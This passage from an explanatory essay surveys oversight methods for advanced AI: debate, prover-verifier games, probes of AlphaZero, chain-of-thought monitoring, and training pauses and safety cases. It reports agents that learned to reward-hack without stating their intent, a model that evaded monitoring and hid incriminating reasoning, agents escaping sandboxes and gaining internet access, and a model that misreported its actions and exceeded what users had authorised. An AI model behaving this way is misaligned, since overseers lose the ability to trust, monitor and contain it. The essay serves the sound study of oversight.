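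The judges in these experiments lacked a text that the debaters could quote, whereas people overseeing superhuman agents would be less capable than the agents themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where a weaker judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges usually did better with debate than with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker than the model it oversaw, it succeeded in about 52% of debates. In three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code, it succeeded in at most 14%.

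Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but also be unable to find the error. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, even though every step looks safe.

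Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a different game in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One player breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns a probability to each. The second player can then express doubt about the argument as a whole without finding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest play can win this game, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many important real arguments meet this condition.

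### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, earned reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers used the known answers to train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover against the new verifier, and repeated this over several rounds.

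The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Training for clarity, however, improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone.

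Like AlphaStar's exploiters, the sneaky prover exposes weaknesses that ordinary play would miss. But the verifier had to learn from problems with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work where nobody knows the answer. A developer would have to train on checkable problems and hope that the clear style and the verifier's judgement carried over to problems that can't be checked.

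### What people have learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so researchers have to look inside its network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material, the safety of the king and threats of checkmate. They ran chess positions through versions of the network from different stages of training and recorded the numbers inside each layer. For each concept, they then fitted a simple formula, called a probe:

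concept ≈ w · z + b

Here z is the list of numbers in a layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form.

AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but many human chess concepts became readable in its network during training. Researchers tried to predict its evaluation of positions from the number of each kind of piece, and the weights moved towards the values that chess teachers use, with a queen worth about nine pawns and a rook about five. Material mattered first, and mobility and king safety became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games by versions trained for 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps and described a similar progression from counting material to judging whether an attack would succeed.

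A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already thought to look for, and the moves that make AlphaZero superhuman may depend on other concepts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find these in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They took positions where AlphaZero's search had clearly preferred one line of play to another and looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

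v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step along the two lines. Each such v was a candidate concept. They kept candidates that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also required a concept to be teachable, which they tested by training an earlier version of the network on examples and checking that it chose better moves in new positions with the same concept.

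Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and solved a third set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the third set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain was one extra puzzle out of 16, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from luck or practice. Still, it is encouraging that people could learn anything from a superhuman program this way. But the students were among the best players in the world, and they had to learn from examples because the concepts had no names. People would find it much harder to extract and learn a model's knowledge of biology fast enough to supervise its experiments.

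### What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning

Language agents seem much easier to follow because they usually write out a chain of thought before acting. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text for signs that an agent intends to misbehave, although it will miss some cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls this opportunity promising but possibly fragile.

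Training can easily make a chain of thought harder to read because reinforcement learning usually scores only the result. A muddled chain earns the same full reward as a clear one if both lead to a passing solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model in early 2025, often wrote chains that mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text clearer but slightly lowered the model's scores.

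Readable text can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning on results made the models' written reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness soon levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

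Penalising an agent for bad intentions in its chain of thought can make its cheating harder to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of a set of serious reward hacks, while one that saw only the agent's actions caught 60%. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the reward, the agent cheated less at first. With more training, it learned to cheat without stating its intention, so the monitor was no longer useful.

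### GPT-6 Astra and the evidence since

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the lead author of the 2025 paper, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

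These tests mainly measure what Astra can do when instructed, rather than what it does on its own. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The test results make the lower flag count harder to interpret, because if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

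Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where the problem comes from. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control their chain of thought when asked. Models that reason well silently need to write less, and those that can control their chain of thought can choose what a monitor sees. Better pretraining and some changes in network design improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Reinforcement learning is therefore only part of the cause, and changing the reward alone probably won't solve the problem.

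Training may still be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(chain; output) = H(output) − H(output | chain)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model's answers are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so H(output) is 1 bit. If someone reading the model's chain of thought can predict which it will be 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the chain provides 0.53 bits of information about the answer. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't trained to evade one. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models the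 researchers had not altered. However, a monitor can use a chain of thought to predict what an agent will do without learning why. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

### Choosing what agents practise

Developers can also control agents earlier by choosing the tasks, the rewards and the order of training. For example, placing CoinRun's coin randomly in a few training levels did more to correct the agent's goal than watching it run to the right would have. This requires someone to know which cases are missing and to check that the existing tasks reward the right thing.

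People can't read all the tasks any more. The counts in DeepSeek's published table of agent tasks add up to 85,267. At ten minutes per task, one person would need about seven working years to review them. Sampling takes less time but can miss rare faults. If 1% of the tasks reward cheating, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% chance. The agent can then learn to cheat from a missed task in every round of training.

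Open-ended systems are harder still to oversee because they make their own tasks, and people choose only the rules for making them. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity. Developers use open-ended search to find solutions they could not have specified, so tight limits may remove the benefit, while loose limits leave them unable to predict what the search will find. Sheth and colleagues extend this to a three-way trade-off between safety, novelty and speed. A drug-discovery system might have to work slowly so that people can validate each result, while a system that makes art can be fast and surprising. They don't measure how steep the trade-off is, but prover-verifier training is one case where the effect of oversight was measured, and it gave up about half its gain in accuracy for clarity.

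Sheth and colleagues also point out that such systems are hard to trace because a small early change can alter everything that follows. Investigators may therefore be unable to rerun the process and isolate what caused a bad result. Sheth and colleagues recommend research on constraints, oversight and safety tests that keep adapting as the system changes. OpenAI had to adapt its tests in this way in July 2026, after limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the existing tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole attempts instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

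### Attackers against defenders

Self-play can supply some of these changing tests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had one model alternate between attacker, writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and defender, responding to them safely. Another model judged each exchange. The attacks were about 22% more varied, by one measure of similarity, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender also resisted attacks better on several tests than one trained against a fixed attacker.

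Liu and colleagues proved that the defender would answer every attack safely if training reached a Nash equilibrium. That condition is hard to meet. KataGo also trained against adversaries, but new attacks kept beating it. The guarantee also depends on the judging model, because "safe" here means whatever that model labels safe.

OpenAI now applies a similar idea to its computer systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environments where the company trains other models. These attempts find flaws that human testers might miss, and a successful escape is a much clearer result than a judge's opinion of a text. But the method tests containment, so it can't show whether the agents inside have learned good goals.

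### Pausing the training

When monitoring and containment fall behind, a developer can pause training until they catch up. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company added. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

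OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour even if everything works as planned, so its isolation has to hold for at least that long.

A second, broader pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI's agents had tested the environments and found ways out of them, which led to repairs. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after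 security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

In the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. The tests succeeded in stopping a release. Their results also show that alignment doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next, even at a company trying hard to improve it. OpenAI planned further reinforcement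 learning on the same base model, and by early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

### Safety cases before training

Developers who pause a training run need a standard for deciding when to resume it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations would be difficult.

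Developers have usually tested a model before release. A safety case for training would have to come earlier, and it would have to cover models that are never meant for release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the case should contain. Developers should find and repair tasks that reward cheating, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to write reasoning that merely scores well. Developers should keep records that nobody can alter, and a run should pause automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered.

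The guidelines include a form of debate between people. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, explains that a colleague who didn't help write the case looks for holes in it and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, but they all work for the company that a veto would delay. After a serious incident, the guidelines say researchers should rerun parts of the training with specific elements changed to find the cause, and publish what they learn. Such reruns would provide the comparison missing from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack.

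Outsiders have since gained some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside them. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that a monitor could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Declining monitorability is directly relevant to the second of these. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

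A company's internal arrangements cannot stop its competitors from continuing, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed common limits a week later. Their first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence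 to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Anthropic has separately delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that it decided this independently of any safety incidents. OpenAI's proposed limits also rely on perplexity, which Pachocki accepts is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its agents more capable by giving them more to practise on.
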